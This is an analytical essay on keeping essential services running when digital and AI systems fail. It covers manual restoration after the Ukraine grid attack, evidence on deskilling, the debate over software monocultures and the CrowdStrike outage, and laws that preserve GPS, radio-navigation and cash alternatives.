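The attackers also tried to make recovery harder. They loaded malicious software onto the devices that carried commands to the substations, so that operators could not close the breakers remotely even if they regained their workstations. They wiped computers and, at one or more of the companies, reconfigured a network-connected backup power supply so that the company's own buildings or computer rooms would lose power during the blackout. They also flooded a call centre with thousands of calls, which stopped customers from getting through.

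Staff travelled to the substations, switched the equipment to manual operation and closed the breakers by hand. All customers had power again within three to six hours, according to SANS. But the companies initially ran the grid without their central control system because it was still infected, and NDTV reported that the affected sites were still under "constrained operations" more than two months later. One likely reason is that the attackers had damaged communications devices beyond repair.

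This is good evidence that a manual fallback can work against a capable opponent. But conditions were fairly favourable, since the breakers still worked, staff knew how to operate them, and the blackout affected a small share of the country's customers. SANS warned that companies which rely more on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems manually.

### Physical limits on the worst outcomes

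The attackers in Ukraine opened breakers, which staff could close again. An attacker who destroys a generator or poisons a water supply does much more lasting harm. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed a method called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering to prevent such outcomes. In the laboratory's 2007 Aurora test, engineers wrecked a diesel generator by opening and closing its breakers out of step with the grid.

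The method has four stages. The operator first chooses the few outcomes it could not tolerate, such as the loss of a generator that takes a year to replace. It then maps the equipment, software, people and suppliers involved. Next, it works out how an attacker could use them to cause those outcomes. Finally, it changes the engineering so that the attack cannot succeed or does much less damage. For the generator, a protective relay with no network connection could hold the breaker open until the generator was back in step with the grid.

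Suppose a waterworks treats 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour and adds 2 grams of a chemical to each cubic metre, or 2 kilograms an hour, and the water becomes harmful at 20 grams per cubic metre. If the dosing pump can deliver 50 kilograms an hour, one bad command could raise the dose to 50 grams per cubic metre. A smaller pump that can deliver only 5 kilograms an hour would limit the dose to 5 grams per cubic metre at normal flow, whether the command came from an attacker, an AI or a tired operator.

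Even this limit assumes that enough water keeps flowing. If the flow falls to 100 cubic metres an hour, the small pump could still produce a dose of 50 grams, so the company would also need a mechanical flow switch that cuts the pump's power when the flow drops. And a small pump would prevent staff from adding a large dose during a contamination emergency.

The method protects only against outcomes its users have thought of. It is also an incomplete fallback, because a dose limit keeps the water from becoming poisonous but does not keep it flowing. It can make a manual fallback more useful, since staff have a much better chance of restarting a service if the equipment is intact.

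### Staff, speed and paper

An operator can estimate how long manual restoration would take. If each visit to a substation takes an hour, including travel, ten crews could restore 30 substations in three hours. The same crews would need 30 hours for 300 substations.

Running a service by hand for weeks takes many more people. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a site at all times takes 168 / 40 = 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Thirty sites would need 126 people, before any allowance for holidays or illness. It is unclear how many substations the Ukrainian companies had to staff continuously, but a company that has cut its field crews because remote control made them unnecessary would struggle to staff its sites this way. Geer calls the inefficiency of manual methods "a cheap price to pay" for resilience, but paying for the extra staff is easier to accept in a rare emergency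 than permanently.

Some tasks are too fast for people to do, no matter how many staff are available. Staff can watch a tank that fills over an hour, but they cannot correct a grid's frequency within seconds. The fallback for these fast tasks has to be automatic at first, which gives staff time to find out what has happened, and they can take over the slower decisions.

Without their screens, staff need other records. Before closing a breaker, a crew has to know whether another crew is repairing the line, because a mistake could kill someone. A printed diagram of the grid goes out of date whenever the equipment changes, so somebody has to keep replacing it. During an outage, staff have to mark every switching action on the same copy of the diagram, or at least tell the person who keeps it.

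Paper records also create work after the outage. Suppose staff write 50 records an hour for 12 hours and can later enter 25 an hour on top of their normal work. Clearing the backlog of 600 records takes another 24 hours. If the operator restarts its AI before then, the incomplete data alone may cause the AI to give bad advice.

Manual methods often have digital components that nobody thinks of as part of the control system. The backup power supply and the call centre in Ukraine are examples. A crew may need an electronic pass to enter a substation, a mobile phone to receive instructions, and a working card terminal to buy fuel. An operator can replace these fairly cheaply with a key, a radio and a fuel tank at the depot, but only if it has noticed the dependence in advance.

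### Do people lose the skill?

A manual fallback also depends on staff who can still do the job. The best-known evidence on how AI affects their skills comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using such a tool in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the tool was on or off.

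Researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before an AI tool was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were very experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

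The study was observational, and much else changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that total colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have had less time or been more tired. He also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead.

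Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the increase and explain that Poland had suspended its screening programme, which left room for more patients from the waiting list. Those patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed.

Another of their results partly supports the critics. In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, which is also below the original 28.4%, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If the tool helps at all, something seems to have made detection worse in the second period even when the tool was on. Loss of skill could explain this, but so could a heavier workload or a different mix of patients.

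*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of skill in a prospective trial in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a less well-validated measure than adenoma detection. The rate went from 28.3% before the AI to 27.2% after its removal among experienced doctors, and from 31.9% to 36.3% among less experienced doctors, though most of that increase disappeared after adjustment.

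The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is uncertain enough to allow for a fall to about 23%. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. That would be reassuring for a hospital, but less so for a control room, where staff may have to take over within minutes of the AI's failure. The Polish study is closer to that situation, although its design is weaker.

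There is still very little evidence from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. Budzyń and two of his co-authors later described their work as intended to generate hypotheses. Finding growths in an image is also a different task from running a power grid.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display.

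This matters for manual operation because closing a breaker is easier than working out which breaker to close when the usual display is missing or wrong. If the same pattern holds in control rooms, an operator could pass a drill on the physical steps and still be unable to diagnose a real failure.

Other studies give less reason for optimism about hand flying. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a test in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. They rated their own skills highly, but their performance on every manoeuvre was below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate. The result does not show that automation was the cause, since the same pilots had not been measured earlier. But it suggests that asking staff whether they could manage without the AI is a poor substitute for testing them.

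### Does practice preserve it?

In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann measured how far 126 airline pilots strayed from the correct path when flying an approach by hand. They compared captains and first officers on short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots make fewer landings and so get less practice. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did.

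This is the best evidence here that regular practice preserves manual skill, and it suggests that an operator should not rely on a few veterans who ran the plant by hand twenty years ago. It is not conclusive, because airlines did not assign pilots to the fleets at random. A stronger test would give some operators regular practice without AI and others none, then compare how well they handled a simulated failure.

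Casner told Inside Science that pilots will lose their reasoning and troubleshooting skills unless they practise them. His team recommended extra practice in flight or in simulators, and some airlines encourage pilots to turn off the automation occasionally. But encouragement may not be enough. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* lists restrictive airline policies among the causes of lost skill, along with pilots' fear that flight-data monitoring will flag their mistakes. Control-room operators who expect to be blamed for working more slowly under manual control will also have a reason to leave the AI on.

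Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in their letter about the colonoscopy study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, that it can be reasonable for people to practise some tasks less when a tool does them reliably. The danger is that an institution fails to preserve the skills it will need when the tool is missing or misleading. They recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and separate records of staff performance with and without it.

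For a control room, the time required may be modest. Suppose 30 operators work in teams of five, and each team works one shift without AI every three months. At three shifts a day, that is 24 of the year's 1,095 shifts, or about 2%. Nobody has established that four shifts a year per team are enough, and the number needed probably differs between tasks. The separate records would help the infrastructure operator find out, because a decline in unaided performance between sessions would mean that the sessions were too far apart or covered the wrong things.

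## The costs of diversity and the case against requiring it

Working one shift in fifty without AI would cost a control room fairly little. A second software platform costs much more, because the organization has to buy, secure and maintain both platforms. Computer security researchers have argued since 2003 about whether a second platform makes the organization safer.

### The 2003 paper and its critics

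In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that the Microsoft Windows monoculture endangered national infrastructure. By one estimate, Windows had 94% of the US consumer market in 2002, so a worm that could infect one computer could infect almost any other. They also argued that Microsoft tied its programs together to stop customers from leaving, and that the resulting complexity created more flaws. They estimated 15 to 35 times as many flaws as in competing systems, based on the amount of code rather than a count of flaws.

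"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" opposed splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company, on the grounds that this would create two monopolies. It recommended that Microsoft publish its interfaces and offer Office on other operating systems, so that customers could switch. It also proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or in government.

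The publisher had a commercial interest in the subject. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represented many of Microsoft's rivals, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rivals Urge Judge to Reject Latest Microsoft Settlement*. The CCIA said the researchers had reached their conclusions independently. Geer's employer, the security firm @stake, fired him and said he had not obtained its approval, according to EDRi, a European digital rights group. The CCIA settled its disputes with Microsoft in November 2004, and Microsoft (2004) announced that it would join the group and compensate it. The Register (2004) put the payment at $19.75 million and reported that the group's president personally received $9.75 million as part of the settlement. None of this affects the technical claim that identical computers share flaws, which the paper's main critics accepted.

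In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Dave Aucsmith replied to Geer that businesses standardize to save on procurement, operation and maintenance, and that every additional platform needs its own version of any custom program. He pointed out that an airline does not diversify its fleet to reduce the chance that one design defect will ground every plane. That is true of a single airline, but a country has several, and passengers stranded by one can often fly with another that uses different aircraft. Diversity between organizations can therefore protect the public even if each organization standardizes, but a town with one water company has no such alternative.

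Bradner (2004) agreed that an organization with ten unrelated operating systems would have only about 10% of its computers at risk from any one flaw. But he thought it would be nearly impossible to find more than three such systems, and he called the talk of monoculture "accurate but irrelevant".

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 paper, identified three flaws in its argument in *Software Monoculture* (2010). First, computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates, and the Storm worm had infected only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, the paper had downplayed the cost of diversity. Experts can lock down a single system better than less expert staff can configure two. Third, two or three platforms provide little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties in South America, and they give attackers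 more ways in. He still considered monocultures dangerous, but thought it more important to invest in protecting the existing infrastructure.

### Three platforms instead of one

Schneier's third objection combines two claims that simple arithmetic can separate. Suppose an organization divides its computers equally among three platforms that share no flaws, and an attacker has a 0.1 chance of compromising each platform in a year. The organization loses all its computers with probability 0.1³ = 0.001 and at least a third with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. With a single platform, it would lose everything with probability 0.1 and otherwise lose nothing. Either way, the average loss is 10% of the computers.

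| Arrangement | Average share lost | Chance of losing everything | Chance of losing something |
|---|---|---|---|
| One platform | 10% | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Three independent platforms | 10% | 0.001 | 0.271 |
| Three independent platforms, each twice as easy to compromise | 20% | 0.008 | 0.488 |
| Three platforms, with half of each one's risk from a shared component | 10% | 0.050 | 0.192 |

Two or three platforms are therefore much better than one at preventing total loss, contrary to Schneier's claim that two is "little better than one". But he was right that they make some loss more likely. Because the average number of computers lost stays the same, the benefit depends on whether large losses are disproportionately harmful. Suppose losing two-thirds of the computers is four times as bad as losing one-third, and losing them all is nine times as bad. If the harm from total loss is set at 1,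 using three platforms instead of one reduces the average harm from 0.1 to 0.04.

This pattern is plausible for essential services. A hospital can send patients elsewhere if a third of the hospitals in its region have failed, but not if they all have. One compromised platform may be enough to leak confidential records, in which case using three platforms would make a leak 2.7 times as likely.

In the third row, smaller platforms are less secure because each has fewer users to pay for its defence. The average loss doubles, though total loss is still far less likely than with one platform. Average harm is lower with three platforms than with one until each platform's risk reaches about 0.21. Total loss is less likely with three platforms until each platform's risk reaches 0.46 (0.46³ ≈ 0.1), but an organization with platforms that weak would lose nearly half of its computers in an average year.

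Rare platforms can also be safer. Freedom to Tinker's *Monoculture* (2004) explains that popular products attract more attackers and that worms spread faster when most of the computers they reach are vulnerable. If avoiding this "monoculture penalty" halved the risk to each of the three platforms, the average loss would fall to 5%.

Shared flaws weaken the case for diversity more. In the last row, all three platforms use a component that has a 0.05 chance of failing each year, which is half of each platform's risk. The chance of total loss is then half of what it would be with a single platform, instead of a hundredth. Even if the shared component caused only a tenth of the risk, total loss would be about eleven times as likely as with fully independent platforms.

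If the service needs all three platforms to work, as Rogers needed both makes of router, diversity raises the probability of an outage to 0.271, which is 2.7 times the probability with a single platform. A rule that only counted platforms would treat this arrangement the same as three systems that can each do the whole job.

### Why Birman and Schneider favoured a monoculture

In 2007 the US Air Force was moving its desktop computers to virtually identical software and wanted to know whether this was dangerous. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, held a workshop for its chief information officer's staff, with speakers including researchers from Microsoft, Google, IBM and several universities. (Schneider is not the Schneier of the 2003 paper.) Their report, Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, recommended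 that the Air Force go ahead. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded the work.

Birman and Schneider divided attacks into three classes:

- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how someone has set up a computer. A monoculture helps here, because experts can prepare one secure configuration for everyone.
- Technology attacks exploit flaws in the software itself. A monoculture makes these worse, since one flaw exposes every computer.
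- Trust attacks start from a compromised computer that others on the network trust. Diversity makes these worse, because the attacker can choose the weakest platform as an entry point.

If an attacker with a foothold on any one of the three platforms in the earlier example could take over the others, the chance of losing everything would be 0.271, compared with 0.1 for the monoculture, and diversity would lose its main benefit. To prevent this, Birman and Schneider proposed limiting how much computers on the same network trust one another.

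In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) recommended automated diversity against technology attacks. This technique randomly changes the internal details of a program on each computer without changing what the program does. Address space randomization, for example, puts data in a different place in each computer's memory, so an attack that relies on finding it in one place will usually fail. Users still see the same program, and administrators still have only one configuration to learn. Birman and Schneider concluded that a monoculture with automated diversity was a sensible defence.

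This conclusion depends on configuration attacks being the most common kind. The workshop participants believed they were but had no data to confirm it, and suggested that the National Security Agency might have some. Birman and Schneider expected attackers to switch to the other two classes once configuration mistakes became rare.

A more serious limitation of automated diversity for infrastructure is that it often turns an intrusion into a crash. That is a good trade for an office computer with confidential files, but a much worse one for a computer that controls a pump. The protection is also only probabilistic, and it doesn't help when a program's designers have specified the wrong behaviour, because every randomized copy still behaves as specified. The workshop therefore provides a good argument against mixing desktop systems for its own sake, but a much weaker one against giving an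 essential service a different backup.

### Did concentration worsen the CrowdStrike outage?

The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, an accident rather than an attack, revived the debate. *CrowdStrike, Antitrust, and Digital Monoculture* (2024), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), blamed decades of weak antitrust enforcement. EFF had asked US regulators a year earlier to address concentration in cloud computing. *Why a security update to Microsoft devices disrupted the economy*, from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, quotes the institute's Europe director making a similar argument.

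EFF's best evidence is a comparison with an earlier CrowdStrike fault, which disrupted computers running two versions of Linux that April. The effect on each machine was similar, but few people noticed because few organizations ran CrowdStrike on those versions. This supports the view that the damage from a bad update depends on how many important computers receive it.

It is less clear whose market share mattered. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Mandated Interoperability Cybersecurity The Fateful Tradeoff Underlying the CrowdStrike Incident* (2024), CrowdStrike had about 20% of its market, and Microsoft said the outage affected less than 1% of Windows machines. Those machines caused so much disruption because many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. National market share is therefore a poor measure of the risk to a particular service. An airport can lose all its check-in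 desks when software fails from a supplier with a small share of the world market.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, also argues that competition policy contributed to the outage. Microsoft had opened the core of Windows to other security companies in consultation with European regulators, who wanted to stop it from favouring its own products. This let more companies write software that could crash the whole computer, so adding suppliers can add points of failure. But a single supplier would not necessarily have been safer, because if Microsoft had kept that access for itself, one faulty Microsoft security update could have reached even more machines.

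Roslyn Layton defended concentration more directly in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Did Concentration Exacerbate the CrowdStrike Outage?* (2024). She argued that large security companies stop attacks every day and that more vendors could mean more frequent faults. The Foundation for American Innovation (2025) lists her as a non-resident senior fellow and senior vice president of Strand Consult, which the Federalist Society describes as a consultancy serving the mobile telecom industry. She reported no conflicts of interest.

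Layton quotes Birman and Schneider as saying that diversity "multiplies the number of distinct attacks that can compromise some platform". She applies their findings to a concentrated market, but they studied one organization that could lock down its own computers. Customers of the same supplier don't share a configuration or a team of experts. Automated diversity would also have helped little in July 2024, when a trusted supplier sent out a file that every sensor was supposed to read.

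Her point about frequency is sound. Suppose every supplier, whatever its size, sends out one disastrous update every 20 years. Five equal suppliers would cause a disaster every four years on average, each affecting a fifth of customers. A monopoly would cause one every 20 years, affecting everyone. In both cases the average customer would be hit once every 20 years, so concentration makes outages larger but no more frequent for any one customer. It is worse only if large outages do disproportionate harm, which is again the open question.

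The two sides largely agree on a cheaper remedy, which is to release updates in stages. Raghavan and Schneier (2024), in *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness*, write that the update would not have been a major failure if CrowdStrike had sent it first to 1% of users and then to 10%. Layton cites a software tester who recommends the same approach. For accidents like this, requiring staged updates would probably prevent more harm per pound or dollar than requiring a second supplier. Staging would do much less against an attacker who can exploit a flaw shared by all the systems.

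### What a second platform costs, and who pays

Participants in this debate seldom estimate what diversity costs. Schneier thought that running two systems would cost less than twice as much as running one, since some expertise overlaps. A systems administrator who commented on his essay guessed at least three times as much, and said he had never met anyone who could keep up with both Windows and Unix. Another reader replied that his organization "could still save the day" with a few Linux and Mac machines when an antivirus update disabled its Windows computers. These remarks are informal, but they suggest that a second platform may give useful protection even if it runs on only a small share of machines.

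Patching is another recurring cost. According to Securosis' *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity*, the Air Force standardized its Windows computers partly to reduce the money and time it spent on patching. With three platforms, staff have to test and install three sets of patches, and the slowest set may leave a vulnerability open for weeks.

The manual backup that NATS priced after its 2023 flight-planning failure is better evidence. At £10.75 million a year, it would pay for itself if it prevented the whole loss from such a failure once every seven to nine years. But a backup can be worth its cost to society and not to the company. If, for illustration, NATS bore only a tenth of the loss, the backup would be worth it to NATS only if such failures happened once every eight to eleven months. Passengers and airlines, who would bear the rest, do not decide whether NATS buys the backup.

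Raghavan and Schneier argue that redundancy reduces short-term profit for both CrowdStrike and its customers. They add that the supplier bears only a fraction of the cost of a failure, because share prices recover, penalties are small and insurance absorbs some losses. Layton replies that the market was already correcting itself. CrowdStrike's shares had lost a quarter of their value, and Delta Airlines was preparing to seek $500 million from CrowdStrike and Microsoft. An insurer estimated that large American companies lost $5.4 billion. Even if Delta's claim succeeded in full, it would cover only about 9% of that, although other customers could sue too.

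A second, less obvious external cost comes from adopting a popular product. Freedom to Tinker explains that a company that does so accepts a higher risk of attack for itself, but also makes the product a more attractive target, which raises the risk for its other users. The company has no reason to count that harm when it chooses, so everyone can end up on the same platform even if they would all be safer with a mixture. But compatibility also has value, so a monoculture does not prove that the market has failed.

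These incentives justify some intervention, but not necessarily a duty to diversify. A government could make companies pay for more of the harm they cause and let them choose between a second supplier, better testing and a manual fallback. But liability is hard to assign. An expert interviewed in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *CrowdStrike Lessons Liability Shields Fuel Risky Practices Expert Warns* divides responsibility among CrowdStrike, Microsoft, customers who accepted automatic updates without checking them, and the regulatory system. Raghavan and Schneier would instead require companies to test repeatedly how their systems fail. They doubt that any fixed list of tests would keep up with changing software. Repeated testing would reveal when two platforms share a component, which a rule requiring two suppliers might not.

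### How AI changes the balance

Much of the older case for diversity assumed that finding a usable flaw took so much skilled work that an attacker who had one might not have another. According to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, this work is becoming much easier to automate. Anthropic's Mythos model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in long-established, essential software, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find similar ones. CSIS also warns that a group of AI agents could attack targets around the world at once.

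CSIS doesn't estimate the cost of finding a flaw, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose an attacker must spend $500,000 to find a usable flaw in one platform. Disabling three different platforms instead of one would then cost the attacker an extra $1 million. If AI reduces the cost per flaw to $5,000, the extra cost is only $10,000, which would hardly deter a hostile state.

Diversity can become more valuable as attacks get easier. If AI raised the chance of compromising each platform from 0.1 to 0.5, using three independent platforms instead of one would reduce the chance of total loss from 0.5 to 0.125. That is a larger absolute reduction than the earlier one, from 0.1 to 0.001. Above a chance of about 0.58 per platform, the absolute benefit starts to shrink. At 0.9, three platforms would reduce the chance of total loss only to 0.729.

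The attacker's AI can also make platforms that share no code more likely to fail together. Suppose that in half of all years attackers have a new model that defenders have not caught up with, and each platform has a 0.19 chance of being lost. In the other years the chance is 0.01. The average is still 0.1, but the chance of losing all three rises from 0.001 to about 0.0034, because the risk goes up for every platform in the same years.

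Defenders can use the same models. If AI helped them reduce each platform's annual risk to 0.01, a single platform would fail completely only once in a hundred years on average. A second or third platform could then prevent very little additional harm, and might not justify its cost. The value of another platform depends largely on whether serious flaws are sparse or dense, the question that Geer left open in his 2024 interview. Repeated AI scans of the same software could help answer it. The case for hardening one platform becomes stronger if each new model finds fewer serious flaws after engineers have fixed the earlier ones. Otherwise, the case for a different backup becomes stronger.

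The evidence that AI helps with repair is less advanced than the evidence that it helps with discovery. CSIS reports that AI can speed up monitoring and some repairs, but the strongest results come from controlled or pilot settings. It also warns that attackers may move faster than defenders during the transition. Local utilities and the volunteers who maintain open-source software need money and expertise to use these tools, and they would have the same difficulty paying for a second platform.

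A patch also protects nobody until an operator installs it. In 2003, Geer and colleagues observed that operators of critical infrastructure avoid casual patching because they cannot risk an interruption. The Slammer worm that year exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for six months. AI might cut the time to write a patch to minutes without changing how long a power company needs to test it. If the company skips the test to keep up with attackers, it risks installing a faulty update like the one that caused the CrowdStrike outage. Fast automatic repair therefore makes a backup that does not receive the same patch at the same time more useful.

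AI also makes alternative software cheaper to write, as the 2026 repeat of the missile-interceptor experiment suggests. But writing is only part of the cost, because the operator still has to connect the second system to its equipment, show that it is safe and train people to use it. If writing accounts for 30% of the system's lifetime cost and AI cuts that part by 90%, the total falls by only 27%.

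CSIS reports that some experts warn that AI-generated code introduces vulnerabilities in over 10% of cases. Programs written separately by AI also tend to share faults. AI could help a small team administer two unfamiliar systems, which would weaken Schneier's objection about expertise, but the AI would then be a shared source of mistakes in both systems.

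## Laws that keep older mechanisms in service

Keeping an alternative that already works avoids the cost of designing a new one. Several governments have tried to keep an older mechanism in service after the market began to abandon it, as Geer wanted for cash. Their laws impose different duties. A duty to study requires someone to examine an alternative and report on it, so an agency can meet this duty and still leave the country without a backup. A duty to provide requires someone to build the alternative or keep it available. A duty to exercise requires people to use it regularly, so that faults and lost skills are discovered before an emergency.

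### The missing backup for GPS

GPS satellites supply precise time as well as position, and phone networks and power grids use that time to synchronize their equipment. The signals are weak when they reach the ground, so an attacker can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). The United States once had a ground-based alternative called LORAN-C, a chain of powerful low-frequency transmitters. In October 2009, Congress allowed the system to end, and the Coast Guard began shutting it down the following February, according to *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*, a page on the government's GPS website.

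The National Timing Resilience and Security Act of December 2018, codified in the U.S. Code as *Alternative timing system*, directs the Secretary of Transportation to provide for a new, reliable backup timing system. The system had to be working within two years and designed to last at least 20. As far as practicable, its signal had to cover a wide area and reach inside buildings and underground.

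The Act's duty to provide the system is "subject to the availability of appropriations", so it has no force unless Congress supplies the money. The Act also tried to pass the cost to a private company. The department could sign an agreement only with a company that would build and run the system at its own expense, accept all the financial risk and hand over 25% of its gross sales for at least ten years. The government could not buy the service until it was working.

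Probably no one would have accepted these terms. GPS is free, so customers would be paying for a signal that many needed only in an outage. With sales of $40 million a year, the company would owe the government $10 million before paying for any transmitters. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *National Timing Resilience and Security Act Roadmap to Implementation* (2021) reported "no clear indication" from a meeting with wireless companies that network providers would pay a subscription.

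The Act required an implementation plan by June 2019. The department published its roadmap in January 2021, a month after the system itself was due to be running, and called it "not an implementation plan". The roadmap reported on a $10 million demonstration of 11 technologies, which Congress had funded through a separate law. In 2022 Congress deleted "land-based" from the Act's main clause, although a later clause still calls for a terrestrial system where practicable.

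The department awarded nine companies over $7 million in June 2024 for further trials, completed the tests a year later and received the report in March 2026, according to the Volpe Center's *Executing Rapid Phase of the U.S. DOT Complementary Positioning, Navigation, and Timing* (2026). Inside GNSS's *5 DOT Awards for CPNT Show Continued Engagement, But Challenges Remain* (2025) describes another round, with two space-based and three ground-based technologies. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for a terrestrial backup, says in *DOT must establish a terrestrial backup for GPS* (2026) that no administration has asked Congress for money to build the system. It also says it understands that every president's budget has sought to repeal the law, but it does not cite the budgets.

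Inside GNSS's *Congress Weighs the State of U.S. PNT* (2026) reports that five witnesses at a House hearing in June 2026 agreed that GPS needed a complement but disagreed on what it should be. Merkhet puts time signals into television broadcasts and is testing them at a power substation. NextNav proposes a system based on 5G phone networks in a radio band that toll collectors and smart meters already use. House appropriators had added wording to a funding bill to stop the communications regulator from pursuing NextNav's plan, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Lawmakers Wary Of NextNav Proposal* (2026).

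In *GPS Backup at Home* (Inside GNSS+, December 2026), Dana Goward was still calling for a national ground-based system. The most hopeful sign he cited was a defence official's October remark about "ground-based GPS" for domestic military bases. The official gave no details, and it is unclear whether civilians could use it.

Some of the proposed backups may also depend on GPS. The Department of Transportation's roadmap notes that GPS is the most widely used source of precise time for communications networks. A positioning service that runs on phone masts therefore needs another source of time, or it will begin to fail some hours after GPS does. Suppose a mast's own clock gains or loses one part in 10¹¹ once it loses the satellite signal. The roadmap gives 1.5 microseconds as the error that networks currently tolerate, and the clock would reach it after:

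1.5 × 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻¹¹ = 150,000 seconds, or about 42 hours

According to the roadmap, 5G is expected to lower the limit to hundreds of nanoseconds. The same clock would stay within a 300-nanosecond limit for about eight hours. Positioning needs even tighter timing, because a radio signal travels 90 metres in 300 nanoseconds. Satellites in lower orbits would not depend on GPS if they kept their own time, but a severe solar storm could disrupt both.

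Other countries have gone further with eLoran, a modern version of the American system that Congress abandoned. The low-frequency eLoran signal is far stronger than the GPS signal, and its transmitters can run on their own atomic clocks. South Korea, which has suffered repeated jamming from North Korea, has converted old Loran stations, and China has extended its network of ground transmitters. Britain ended a trial navigation service in 2015, after France and Norway switched off the stations it relied on. It later decided to develop eLoran again. In November 2026, the British government was still asking industry about systems for use when satellite signals are degraded, according to the RNT Foundation's *RFI* (2026). Britain's reversal fits Geer's warning that mechanisms are expensive to rebuild after they have decayed.

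### A smaller network of radio beacons

Under a policy published in 2016, the FAA decided to keep part of its network of VOR beacons, enough to serve as a backup. A VOR beacon is a ground transmitter that lets an aircraft determine its direction from the beacon, so a pilot can fly from one to the next. An earlier article in Flying reported that over 95% of the beacons had passed their economic service life and that replacing them would cost $1 billion.

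The FAA's *Very High Frequency Omnidirectional Range Minimum Operational Network (VOR MON)* gives the coverage standard. Across the contiguous United States, an aircraft should receive a signal from 5,000 feet above the ground, and should be within 100 nautical miles of an airport where it can land without GPS, distance-measuring equipment, an automatic direction finder or surveillance by controllers. The AOPA's *VOR minimum operational network* notes exceptions in parts of the rural West, where the old network could not meet the 100-mile standard either. (AOPA represents aircraft owners and pilots.)

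The height in this standard makes a smaller network possible. VOR signals travel roughly in straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits their range. Over flat ground, an aircraft at h feet can receive a beacon from about 1.23 × √h nautical miles away, which is 87 miles at 5,000 feet and 39 miles at 1,000 feet. By planning for the greater height, the FAA could extend a beacon's official range from 40 to 70 nautical miles, which roughly triples the area it covers. Aircraft needed no new equipment. The FAA's *Backup Navigation During a GPS Disruption* (2025) reports that by July 2025 the agency had removed 200 of the 302 beacons it no longer needed and planned to keep 594.

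The FAA pays for the ground network of beacons, and aircraft operators pay for the receivers. Airlines and most other commercial operators must carry an independent navigation system that doesn't use GPS. Private aircraft with an enhanced type of GPS receiver don't have to, so some may carry nothing that can use the beacons.

The duty to exercise the backup is weaker. A pilot who flies by VOR on instruments must have checked the receiver within the past 30 days, but this check does not test the pilot's skill. US rules also require instrument pilots to fly six approaches in six months to stay current, but all six can use GPS. The FAA only advises pilots to practise with VOR, and warns them not to load the VOR approach into the GPS unit. A pilot who loads it can complete a practice session without learning whether the backup works on its own.

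The network's future is less secure than these figures suggest. The FAA's *Distribution of known areas of low-altitude VOR gaps in coverage* (2026), a proposal for a charting meeting, says that the programme ended "prematurely", that gaps in coverage remain and that many beacons are out of service. It recommends shading the gaps on pilots' charts. This is a single source and does not explain why the programme ended, but its author worked on the network. The proposal also says that some of the gaps emerged when flight checks showed that certain beacons did not reach as far as planned. Without those checks, the FAA's maps would have shown coverage that pilots could not use.

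### Cash laws and offline cards

Massachusetts, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Colorado require shops to accept cash. The 1978 Massachusetts law forbids retailers to discriminate against cash buyers and requires them to accept legal tender. Geer's claim that Massachusetts was the only state with such a requirement is now out of date, because New Jersey and Rhode Island passed similar laws in 2019 and Colorado did so in 2021. Philadelphia, San Francisco and New York City have their own rules. Norway made its rule stricter in October 2024, and shops there must generally accept cash for purchases of up to 20,000 kroner.

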